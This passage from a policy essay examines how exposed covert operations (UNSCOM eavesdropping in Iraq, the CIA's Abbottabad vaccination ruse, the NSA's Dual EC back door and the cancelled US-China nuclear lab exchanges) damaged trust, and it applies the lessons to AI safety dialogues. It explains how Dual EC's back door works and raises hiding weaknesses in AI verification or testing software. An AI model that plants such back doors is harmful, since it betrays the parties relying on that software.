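UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, immediately before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. The Post and the Boston Globe revealed Shake the Tree in January 1999, and the article about the hidden antennas followed in March. So the exposure can't have ended the inspections, though it could have kept inspectors out for longer.

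| Date | Event | Time since the inspectors left |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws; the United States and Britain bomb Iraq | 0 |
| January 1999 | Newspapers reveal the eavesdropping that UNSCOM's leaders knew about | About 1 month |
| 2 March 1999 | The Washington Post reveals the hidden antennas | About 2½ months |
| December 1999 | The Security Council replaces UNSCOM | 12 months |
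| April 2000 | The Council approves the new body's plan | About 16 months |
| November 2002 | Inspections resume | About 47 months |

Iraq had other reasons to keep inspectors out, since it had resisted them for years and two of UNSCOM's main supporters had just bombed it. The Security Council later tried to repair the system by creating UNMOVIC, whose rules dealt directly with Iraq's complaint about spying. Iraq still refused to let the new body in, which also suggests that spying was not the main obstacle. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz repeated on 17 April 2000 that Iraq had no intention of letting inspectors return (Rice 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*).

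DVIDS, an American military news service, reported that inspections were due to restart around 27 November 2002. By then the United States was threatening war, and a new UN resolution had given Iraq strict deadlines. The gap of almost four years began because of the bombing and the refusal that followed, and the threat of war explains its end better than any recovery of trust does.

The spying may have done harm before anyone published it. If Iraqi officers found the antennas when they took the relays apart, Iraq had private proof that UNSCOM's equipment was part of an American operation, while UNSCOM's chairmen knew nothing about it. Iraq might then have obstructed the inspectors partly for a reason they couldn't understand. But it had obstructed them long before 1996, and no public evidence shows that it found the antennas.

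Exposure had a clearer effect on the debate over what should follow. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999) reports that Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's elimination and that the new charges seemed likely to strengthen such calls. Yet on 27 March a UN panel recommended that monitoring continue and become, if anything, more intrusive. It wanted UN employees to do the work wherever possible, instead of experts lent by governments. So even people who disagreed about Iraq could agree that the inspectors should not work for the US government.

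### A new body with new rules

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained. UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, wrote a plan under which the UN would pay the staff and, as the UN Charter requires, no government could give them instructions. Experts paid by governments could join only in special circumstances and with his express approval.

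The plan also made a single office, together with the chairman, responsible for receiving intelligence from governments. The inspectors were not to send any information back, though they could talk to a government to clarify what it had told them or to explain what would be useful. Rice links this rule to the allegations about UNSCOM.

These rules would have made the relay operation more difficult. Its technicians would have needed UN contracts, and they would have broken those contracts by reporting to Washington what they heard. A government could still have recruited a UN employee or hidden an antenna in equipment it sold to UNMOVIC. The rules mainly gave honest inspectors a clear duty to refuse requests to spy, and gave the chairman grounds to dismiss anyone who agreed.

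The change also left UNMOVIC with less experience. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained could apply for jobs at UNMOVIC but had to compete with outsiders. The Washington Institute reports that the Council gave itself a larger role in managing UNMOVIC, which made it less independent than UNSCOM. It also reports that some Council members pressed Blix not to appoint experienced arms control specialists, because they wanted to placate Iraq. Countries that object to spying may also have other reasons to want a weaker inspectorate.

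UNMOVIC worked reasonably well once Iraq let it in. When Blix (2003) addressed the Security Council on 27 January, 60 days after inspections resumed, his teams had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites (*Hans Blix, Chief U.N. weapons inspections report on Iraq*). Iraq had given them access to every site they asked to see, promptly in all but one case. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and the inspectors left. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, UNMOVIC then monitored Iraq only by satellite until the Council closed it in 2007. UNMOVIC had therefore shown that inspectors could work in Iraq again, but it had too little time to show whether the new rules could have kept Iraq's trust.

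### The vaccination drive in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted proof before American forces entered the territory of a partner country. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination drive and collect DNA from the children in the compound. The CIA could then compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

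Afridi hired junior health workers who knew nothing about the espionage. In March 2011 they began giving children hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, without the consent of Pakistan's health authorities. A few weeks later they moved to the suburb where the compound was. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. Pakistan later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

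Many Pakistanis already distrusted vaccination. The Scientist's *CIA Fakes Vaccination Program* reports that in 2007 clerics spread a false rumour that polio vaccination was cover for an American plot to sterilise Muslims, after which 24,000 parents refused it. The Pakistani Taliban had also campaigned against vaccines for years. In a religious edict of June 2012, they cited Afridi, who really had worked for the CIA, to argue that polio workers could be spies.

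### How much vaccination fell

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared vaccination rates among children born before and after the July 2011 disclosure, and across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Parents in districts where these parties were popular were more likely to hear the Taliban's propaganda and to believe it. A before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading, because floods, conflict or changes in health services could also have altered the rate.

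The study used a household survey that covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable. It measured Islamist support by the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann classified children according to when parents usually decide about a vaccine. Most children who get the polio vaccine have their first dose within three months of birth, so most parents of children born more than three months before the disclosure had already decided. Parents of children born after July 2011 had heard or could have heard about the ruse before they decided. For polio, the researchers left children born in between out of their main comparison. They used a longer period for measles because children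 receive that vaccine later.

Invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose that the vaccination rate rises from 60 to 63 per cent in a district with little Islamist support and falls from 50 to 38 per cent in one with strong support. The second district has lost 12 percentage points, but the first suggests that it would otherwise have gained 3. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 15 points, or 30 per cent of the original rate. In the actual study, a regression makes this comparison across all districts:

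*Y* = *β* × *Post* × *I* + effects of birth month, district and age + other controls + error

Here *Y* is 1 if the child's card shows the vaccine and 0 otherwise. *Post* is 1 for children born after the disclosure and 0 for those born well before it. *I* is the district's support for Islamist parties, and *β* measures how much further vaccination fell as that support increased. The method assumes that, without the disclosure, vaccination would have followed similar trends in districts with high and low support. Rates in the two groups followed similar trends before July 2011, which makes this assumption more credible.

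Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination declined by between 23 and 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. They also found 0.8 more polio cases per district for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, enough to double the average. In a summary for the University of Warwick, they report that vaccination rates remained stable where support was low.

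The CIA had used hepatitis B vaccine, but parents also became less likely to vaccinate their children against other diseases or to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. Vaccination fell further among girls than boys, which fits the rumour that the polio vaccine would sterilise Muslim girls. The effect was concentrated in districts where many people didn't follow or trust mainstream media. Local records showed no sign that health workers had organised fewer vaccination drives in districts with strong Islamist support, so the decline seems to have come mainly from parents being less willing to accept vaccines.

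The study can't separate the effect of the news from that of the Taliban's use of it, because they reached parents together. The regression would also have missed any fall in vaccination that was equal everywhere, because it would have treated that fall as part of the general trend. The stable rates in low-support districts make a large nationwide fall unlikely, although vaccination there might otherwise have risen. The survey also left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban were strongest. A 2016 review, *Eradicating polio in Pakistan*, cites a survey in which 25 per cent of residents there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 per cent in areas with little conflict.

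### Violence against vaccinators

The Taliban began a campaign of killing vaccination workers in July 2012. That December, gunmen killed several workers in Karachi, including a teenage girl, and the authorities suspended the polio drive. These attacks can't explain most of the measured fall in vaccination, since the children in the study were born before the killings began.

Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, counted 362 attacks connected with polio vaccination in 14 countries between 1998 and 2024. Pakistan accounted for 497 of the 717 deaths and injuries. They found substantial increases there after the CIA's drive. Attacks worldwide peaked at 51 in 2014, and the second-highest total was 42, in 2024. News reports and registries miss some attacks, and Badizadegan and Thompson could not calculate the risk per worker because they did not know how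 many people took part in the campaigns.

They also cannot say how many of the attacks would have happened without the ruse, and they mention armed conflict, propaganda and bans on vaccination as other reasons for the violence in Pakistan. In May 2014 the CIA told the New York Times that militants had attacked aid workers in Pakistan for years before the bin Laden raid. That is a fair point about timing, but the edict of June 2012 shows that the Taliban were using the ruse to justify their opposition to polio workers.

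### The American pledge

In January 2013 the deans of 12 American schools of public health wrote to ask President Obama to promise that the government would not repeat the practice. They warned that covert activity endangered present and future health work abroad (Newswise, 2014). They recalled that the director of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, had sought a similar promise from President Kennedy.

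The White House replied on 16 May 2014 that the CIA would make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers anywhere in the world, and would not seek or exploit genetic material from the programmes. The CIA's director, John Brennan, had adopted this policy in August 2013, but the government had not made it public, as CBS News' *CIA says it will not use vaccine programs for spying* notes. For nine months, therefore, the policy could not reassure parents or militants who suspected vaccinators, even if it kept the CIA from using them.

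The deans had asked about health programmes in general. The promise covered only vaccination and only the CIA, so it did not stop the CIA from using a malaria project as cover, or another intelligence agency from using vaccination. Outsiders also could not check whether the CIA kept the promise. It still had some value, because a future exposure would show that the government had broken its word as well as misused a health programme.

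Vaccination began to recover before the policy existed. In an earlier draft, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2019) found a weaker effect among children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying books and videos in which clerics declared vaccines safe and acceptable under Islam. This may explain the change, though they did not test it separately. Pakistani parents could hear the clerics' assurance from people they already trusted, unlike the promise from the U.S. government, which had deceived them.

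The recovery didn't end resistance to vaccination. Khan, Ashfaq and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a three-dimensional narrative to counter polio vaccine refusal in Charsadda*, interviewed polio programme staff and parents who had refused the vaccine in one north-western district. Fear of American and Jewish conspiracies was the main reason for refusal. *A critical overview of the recent resurgence of polio in Pakistan*, published in 2025, cites a UNICEF survey in which up to 23 per cent of parents in high-risk districts had refused polio drops at least once. Both findings come from the places with the worst problems, so they don't show how vaccination changed nationally. They also don't show how much of the later distrust came from the ruse, since similar rumours had circulated before it.

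### What carries over to AI safety dialogues

Much of the harm fell on people who had known nothing about the operations. UNSCOM's inspectors could no longer defend their work against Iraq's accusations, and vaccinators faced greater suspicion and danger because of a vaccination drive most of them had never heard of. A scientist who had helped to run an honest AI safety dialogue could be in a similar position to Ekeus. She might be cleared of blame because she hadn't known about a unilateral AI plan, but she would still have to explain how someone had used her meetings without her noticing.

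The news did the most damage where someone was ready to exploit it. Iraq could use the revelations to defend a refusal it had already made, and the Taliban could cite the CIA's vaccination drive in its existing campaign against vaccines. If someone exposed a unilateral AI plan, Chinese newspapers that already call American safety proposals a pretext could use the news in the same way, and so could Americans who oppose talks with China. Stable vaccination rates in districts with little Islamist support suggest that other people may react much less strongly. A dialogue might keep the confidence of scientists who know one another but lose the support of officials in both countries.

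The Pakistani case also weakens the earlier assumption that news of a plan unconnected to a dialogue would leave a rival's trust unchanged. The government's polio campaign was separate from the CIA's vaccination drive, yet parents refused its vaccine. They could not easily tell honest vaccinators from spies, and the Taliban told them not to try. Chinese institutes know more about the organisers of AI dialogues than most parents knew about vaccinators, but a Chinese ministry that had to decide quickly might suspend every dialogue with Americans.

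The Security Council and the CIA both changed their arrangements after the exposures, but neither change was enough by itself to restore cooperation. The Council set up a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, nine months after the Post's article, but Iraq kept it out for two and a half years after the Council had approved UNMOVIC's plan. The CIA gave up a method of spying about two years after The Guardian's article, but the first signs of recovery in Pakistan came before the agency's promise to stop.

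UNSCOM is an imperfect comparison because the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country that was hiding weapons. State Department spokesman James Rubin argued at the time that it set no precedent for other arms control, which countries accept voluntarily. Butler feared that the spying would help everyone who opposed serious arms control. Rubin's distinction is not very reassuring for AI dialogues, because a Chinese institute that felt deceived could stop attending, whereas Iraq could stop cooperating only by defying the Security Council and risking being bombed again.

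The Iraqi case is closer to proposals for verifying limits on AI training. If China let foreign technicians install monitoring equipment in a data centre, it would have to consider whether the equipment could also transmit the location of backup power supplies or the timing of training runs. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese equipment. A test showing that the equipment sent the right information would not rule out spying, because UNSCOM's relay stations did the job Iraq had agreed to while also intercepting its army's communications.

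The Pakistani study measures decisions by thousands of households, many of which had little reliable information about vaccines. Scientists in a dialogue can question their colleagues, ask for records and judge technical explanations, so they may be less likely to blame everyone involved. But the scientists would have a more direct reason to leave than the parents had to refuse a vaccine. The CIA was looking for bin Laden and did not intend to harm the children it vaccinated, while a plan to disable Chinese AI would target the laboratories whose scientists attended the meetings.

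## Two scientific channels under suspicion: encryption standards and nuclear laboratory exchanges

Cryptographers and nuclear weapons scientists are more like the people who attend AI safety dialogues than Pakistani parents are. Cryptographers can check one another's mathematics, and weapons scientists can often tell when a visitor's question goes too far. Two cases show how such experts and their governments react to suspicion. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) had slipped a weakened method into international encryption standards. In 1999, a committee of the US Congress accused China of using exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories to steal secrets.

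### A random-number generator with a hidden key

An encrypted message is safe only if nobody can guess the key that unlocks it, so computers need random numbers to make keys. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website that collects research on the affair, explains that anyone who can predict these numbers can decrypt messages and forge new ones. Physical sources of randomness are too slow for the number of keys the internet needs, so software stretches a short random number into a long sequence that looks random.

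Dual EC was a standard method of doing this. It used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points one can multiply by whole numbers. At each step the generator takes a secret number *s*, releases most of the digits of *s* × *Q* as its output, and uses *s* × *P* to make the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked a number *d*, set *P* = *d* × *Q*, and kept *d*. Then

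*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

so that person could multiply the output by *d*, get the next secret number and predict everything that followed.

Suppose *P* and *Q* were ordinary numbers, with *Q* equal to 7 and *d* equal to 3, so that *P* is 21. With a secret number of 5, the generator releases 35 (5 × 7) and makes its next secret from 105 (5 × 21). Someone who knows *d* can calculate 105 by multiplying the released 35 by 3. Anyone could find *d* in this example by dividing 21 by 7, but on a suitable elliptic curve nobody knows a practical way to calculate it from *P* and *Q*, so only the person who chose the points would have it. The real generator holds back a few digits of each number, but a computer can quickly try the possibilities. A hidden way past encryption like this is called a back door.

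### How the NSA got it approved

*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how the NSA avoided the people most likely to notice a flaw in the Dual EC algorithm. The agency first took Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute, whose membership fees keep most universities from joining, and to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which admits only national standards bodies. NIST, which sets encryption standards for the civilian part of the US government, started later and relied on the work of those two organizations.

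A NIST researcher asked how the NSA had generated the two points used in Dual EC and learned that the agency had said not to talk about it. Outside cryptographers complained that Dual EC was very slow and its output not quite random. NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the method and found no evidence, but it did not ask whether corruption was possible. The NSA said it needed approval for devices that already used Dual EC. NIST, which then had four cryptographers on staff, approved Dual EC in 2006 as one of four random-number generators.

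The next year two researchers pointed out publicly that whoever chose the points might hold the key to them. Project Bullrun records that the standards stayed in force anyway. On 5 September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The first articles did not name Dual EC, but cryptographers recognised it at once. The claim that the NSA has *d* is still an inference, though a strong one.

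Reuters reported in December that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a toolkit that other software makers used. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had also adopted Dual EC, apparently at the Defense Department's request. According to Bloomberg, hackers linked to the Chinese government altered the parameters in Juniper's version in 2012, which gave them access to the back door. A planner who hid a weakness in shared AI testing software would also risk losing control of it.

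Suspicion also spread to work that was probably sound. NIST had recommended 15 other elliptic curves since 1997, all generated by the NSA. Nobody had complained about them for 16 years, but after the leak some cryptographers began to doubt them. Kostyuk and Landau found no evidence for these doubts, and by the time they wrote, nobody had found a weakness in the curves. Standards groups still considered replacements, and Google chose a curve by the independent academic Daniel Bernstein, which became the industry's usual choice. Some of the experts, though better informed than the Pakistani parents, also rejected a product because of who had made it.

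### The dispute over Simon and Speck

In June 2013, shortly before the leak about encryption standards, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two new ciphers (methods of scrambling data) for small devices with little computing power. NIST encouraged the agency to let outsiders examine them at conferences and standards organisations, and the proposal to standardise them reached ISO in October 2014. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, explain that ISO approval was attractive because world trade rules urge governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. A country would therefore find it harder to justify blocking products that used an ISO-approved cipher.

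Four countries responded to the first consultation. Russia and the United States were in favour, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, objected. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, someone raised the NSA's past sabotage of standards. Debby Wallner, the head of the American delegation, had worked on standardising Dual EC. Two experts who attended recall her saying that the NSA had apologised and that it was time to move on.

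More than a dozen of the experts involved still feared a back door, according to a Reuters report quoted in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017). Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." He cited Snowden's documents and said that many people at the NSA thought their job was to subvert standards.

The experts also objected on technical grounds, because the NSA had released Simon and Speck without explaining which attacks it had tried against them and why it thought they were safe. Cipher designers normally publish such an explanation, which saves others from repeating the work. The NSA published one in 2017, under pressure, but critics found that its section on security mostly repeated outside research. The agency's representatives then refused to say whether they had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later discovered,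 or whether they knew of any others.

The ciphers' backers did make concessions, withdrawing the versions that encrypted data in 48-bit blocks and then every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. But the smaller versions were the main reason to want the ciphers, because they ran best on cheap devices. Under ISO's rules, a two-thirds majority could count as consensus if officials were unsure whether consensus existed. Support for the proposal was close to two-thirds in three ballots.

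| Meeting that considered the ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Wuhan, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

One country changing sides would explain the difference between the last two ballots. In Wuhan the working group gave up on consensus. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained.

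Despite the defeat, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification, the technology behind many electronic tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

It is hard to say how much of the rejection was due to Dual EC. Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the discussions and were critical of the NSA's conduct, attribute it to both an erosion of trust and a lack of need. The existing standard cipher was good enough for most purposes, and ISO had already approved others for small devices. The working group said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had written in 2017 that he didn't trust the NSA either, but in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) he doubted that Simon and Speck had back doors.

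These views are compatible. An intelligence agency tends to keep its analysis secret whether or not a cipher contains a trap, so its refusal to answer is only weak evidence of one. But the refusal also leaves people without the evidence that could have reassured them. Before 2013 many experts might have given the agency the benefit of the doubt. Afterwards they wanted proof, and they lost little by insisting on it because they could manage without the ciphers.

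### How NIST regained trust

NIST had endorsed Dual EC, but it recovered much faster than the NSA. Within days of the leak, it advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. It withdrew Dual EC in April 2014. An internal review concluded that NIST had not expected the NSA to behave as an adversary and so had no protection against it.

NIST then asked outside experts to examine how it made standards. One of them, Ronald Rivest, who co-invented a widely used encryption method, wanted all communication between NIST and the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. The reviewers wanted NIST to have enough expertise to assess the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. They did not ask NIST to cut ties with the NSA, since the law requires it to consult the agency.

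By 2019 NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers and was hosting five or six guest researchers a year, some paid by foreign governments. Under rules published in 2016, it accepts proposals for standards only in writing and names the NSA as designer whenever the agency has contributed, though the law may prevent it from naming individual staff. These rules, like UNMOVIC's in Iraq, give honest staff a procedure to cite. But they can't rule out private conversations, and Bernstein continued to suspect a back channel between NIST and the NSA.

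The more persuasive measure was an open competition, which NIST had used before. In the late 1990s, researchers from around the world submitted designs for a new standard cipher and tried to break one another's. Only one of the 15 entries was entirely American, and a Belgian design won. In 2015 NIST began a similar effort to find encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which may eventually break some current methods. It received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries.

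Participants in such a contest don't have to trust NIST very far, because their own colleagues and rivals do much of the checking. A senior cryptographer from Asia told Kostyuk and Landau that this checking gave NIST's work its value. Participants also had an incentive to enter, since a method that NIST chose would be used worldwide. Steve Lipner, who advised the US government on computer security, saw Dual EC as something "that happened" to NIST rather than something it had caused.

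NIST also had little competition. The European Union has excellent cryptographers but treats encryption largely as a matter of national security, which is left to member states. Germany and France opposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency the means to set standards. Companies could rarely persuade rivals that they were impartial. No other body combined NIST's money, experience and guaranteed market, since civilian US agencies often have to use its standards. Kostyuk and Landau concluded in 2022 that no credible alternative had emerged in the decade after the leak.

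The winning cipher from the earlier competition went into Wi-Fi, web browsing and ISO's own standards before anyone learned of the back door. The evidence of recovery afterwards is mostly about who took part and what they said. It shows that researchers returned, but it reveals much less about how far governments that distrust Washington use the later standards. Ashur and Luykx list China, Korea, Russia and Japan as examples of countries with their own preferences in ciphers. These preferences could come from industrial policy or a wish for independence, so they don't show that Dual EC drove China away. Kostyuk and Landau report that other countries are unwilling to adopt Chinese and Russian standards because both states use their legal systems to support surveillance.

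### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories grew out of earlier visits. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited Los Alamos and later arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to tour nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. Learning the depth and geology of the test tunnels helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. In return, the Americans offered their expertise in tracking nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements.

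A formal programme followed after Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to set one up (Prindle 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved. The laboratories' main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, led the effort, which aimed partly to help China keep its weapons secure.

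The exchanges ran from 1995 to 1998. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China was using them to obtain classified information about nuclear weapons, and the programme was cancelled, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The Chinese government denied stealing any nuclear secrets and said plenty of information on American weapons was openly available. The Arms Control Association reported that outside experts and some of the committee's own members questioned its conclusions. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues published an assessment disputing the allegations about nuclear weapons and missile technology.

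The committee had suggested that contacts between the scientists were uncontrolled. Marco Di Capua, who worked in arms control at the Livermore laboratory, replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. He thought the programme was only beginning to produce benefits. Livermore was one of the accused laboratories, so he had reason to defend it, but his claim about the controls was specific enough for an investigator with access to the files to check.

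The exchanges might have stopped for a while anyway, because China pulled back from contacts with the United States after the Belgrade bombing in May 1999.

The thin record of what happened next does not show whether unofficial talks between the two countries' arms control scientists continued without a break. Medeiros (2001) describes consultations with Chinese policymakers in Beijing before a successful conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which hints that arms control contacts did not depend on the laboratories. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a centre in Beijing for training and technical work on nuclear security. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratory exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work.

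### What the cases imply for AI

After Dual EC, experts distinguished between the agency that had planted the back door and the one that had approved it. Allies might likewise distinguish between a safety institute and the planners who had used it without its knowledge, especially if they had no good substitute for its work. They might keep writing guidance with the institute but refuse any test software from the government behind the plan. ISO's experts, who came largely from friendly countries, similarly refused the NSA's ciphers more than four years after the leak.

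CAISI, which is part of NIST, would find NIST's example hard to follow. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, so NIST could invite anyone to inspect its candidates. A safety institute can't safely publish its most dangerous tests, so CAISI would have to ask partners to accept some of its work unseen, as the NSA asked ISO's experts to do. CAISI also has a duty to assess adversaries' AI, so a Chinese partner would have less reason to see it as the NSA's victim.

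The nuclear case is more worrying for the scientists' dialogues. The earlier calculations were about when a suspicious rival would leave, but here the accusation came from the American side, and the Americans' own government ended the programme. If an exposed plan were Chinese, members of Congress could similarly accuse American scientists of carelessness, whatever the scientists thought of their colleagues. Even without an exposure, an allegation that a dialogue had leaked secrets might be enough to end it. Rules about what participants may discuss would help them answer such an allegation, but the laboratories had such rules, and Di Capua's defence did not save the programme.

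NIST regained researchers' trust within about two years, while the laboratory exchanges had still not resumed 15 years after the Cox Report. Nuclear weapons are far more sensitive than a public standard, so this comparison doesn't show that an accusation does more harm than proof. But proof did give NIST a fault it could correct, by withdrawing Dual EC and changing the procedure that had let it through. The laboratories maintained that their controls had worked, so they had no comparable fault to correct, and they couldn't easily prove that no secret had leaked in conversation. An AI dialogue accused of serving as cover would have the same difficulty if its only defence was a list of attendees and a joint statement.

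## What recovery would require

If a plan for unilateral AI intervention were exposed, honest and dishonest hosts of a dialogue would both say that they had known nothing about it, so a rival could not tell them apart by that statement alone. To recover, honest hosts would have to do something that dishonest ones would avoid.

### Costly signals

Such acts are costly signals, which persuade only if a party with bad intentions would be unwilling to send them. Kydd (2000) concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. They usually should be, because a state that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which only an untrustworthy state wants.

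Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a game played for money. In each of two rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only how likely the other is to be benign.

| What happens | A benign player earns | A hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1 | $0.67 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1 |
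| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | $0 | $0 |

The first round pays the same amounts multiplied by a stake, which Yoder and Haynes varied from 0.2 to 2. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round to look benign gives up 33 cents times the stake, whatever the other player does. A benign partner may then cooperate in the second round, which lets the hostile player defect and earn $1 instead of 33 cents. If one player in three is benign, the chance of that extra 67 cents is worth about 22 cents, so pretending is profitable only when the stake is below two thirds. A benign player, who also hopes for a cooperative second round, will risk cooperating at any stake up to 2. At stakes between two thirds and 2, cooperating in the first round therefore shows that a player is benign.

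More generally, if *t* is the chance that a player is benign and *t* is below one half, the stake has to lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). If one player in ten is benign, the stake has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. A suitable stake always exists, as Kydd argued, but the range narrows as trust falls, which makes it easier to set the stake too low or too high.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. At the lowest stake, fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first stake was intermediate, which is consistent with Kydd's reasoning. But when only one player in three was benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at stakes from 0.4 to 1, whereas in the model all of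 them cooperate at 0.8 and 1.

The result suggests that costly signals work least well where trust is already low, as it would be after an exposure. But the players were students playing for about a dollar, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often ministries would fail.

A dialogue's hosts could signal their honesty by offering to open its files to outside investigators, because the files would hurt guilty hosts more than innocent ones. In the earlier example, news that a participant had known of a plan emerged from 155 dialogues. Of these, 60 were cover and 95 were honest, so the chance of cover was 39 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest hosts would open their files, with the rest refusing for reasons such as privacy, and that only 20 per cent of dishonest hosts would agree. Then 76 honest dialogues and 12 false ones would open their files, and the chance of cover after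 such an offer would fall to about 14 per cent. An institute that accepts up to a 20 per cent chance of cover would return. After a refusal, the chance of cover would rise to about 72 per cent.

### Apology and denial

Hosts would also have to decide what to say. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 business students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. The recruiter mentions a report that the applicant once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of competence, and others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either took responsibility, apologised and promised not to do it again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

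An apology generally worked better when the charge was ignorance, and a denial worked better when it was dishonesty. The difference appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how competent they thought she was or their general willingness to take a risk on her. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people accept that a competent person can sometimes perform badly, but assume that only a dishonest person cheats. An apology for cheating therefore confirms to them that she is dishonest.

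In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. Overall, they trusted her more after an apology than after a denial if the ruling went against her, and more after a denial if it cleared her. But when she was guilty of deliberate cheating, they trusted her almost as much on most measures after a false denial as after an honest apology. Neither response seems to have restored trust completely.

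Later studies have given mixed results. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), 282 students in Sweden read news reports that a fictional energy company had paid bribes. Even when the reports described hidden-camera footage of a bribe, a denial did more than an apology for the company's reputation for integrity and goodwill, but students were no more willing to rely on the company after a denial than after an apology. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, calls apology a "double-edged sword" because participants found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but it also had effects that damaged trust. A researcher who studied press coverage of real companies in the week after a crisis told ASU News, in *When companies say 'sorry,' it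 doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), that an apology can backfire because it admits a lack of integrity.

The students' judgments are weak evidence that a guilty developer should lie, because they had only a few minutes to judge a stranger or an invented company and could not investigate. A foreign ministry has an intelligence service and expects to deal with the same people for years. DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* warns that people can treat a denial as a further violation. The State Department took that risk in 1999 when it dismissed Iraq's spying charges as propaganda. Different parts of a state can also react differently, so the scientists in a delegation might accept an apology that their ministry then used as a confession.

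An experiment on deception is closer to the case of a secret plan. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, found that trust damaged by untrustworthy behaviour could recover after a consistent series of trustworthy acts. If the other party had also deceived them, people's trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same series of trustworthy acts. Compensation may not restore trust either. In both experiments reported in *Is Trust for Sale?*, compensation repaired trust after failures of competence, but in the first it did not repair trust after failures of integrity.

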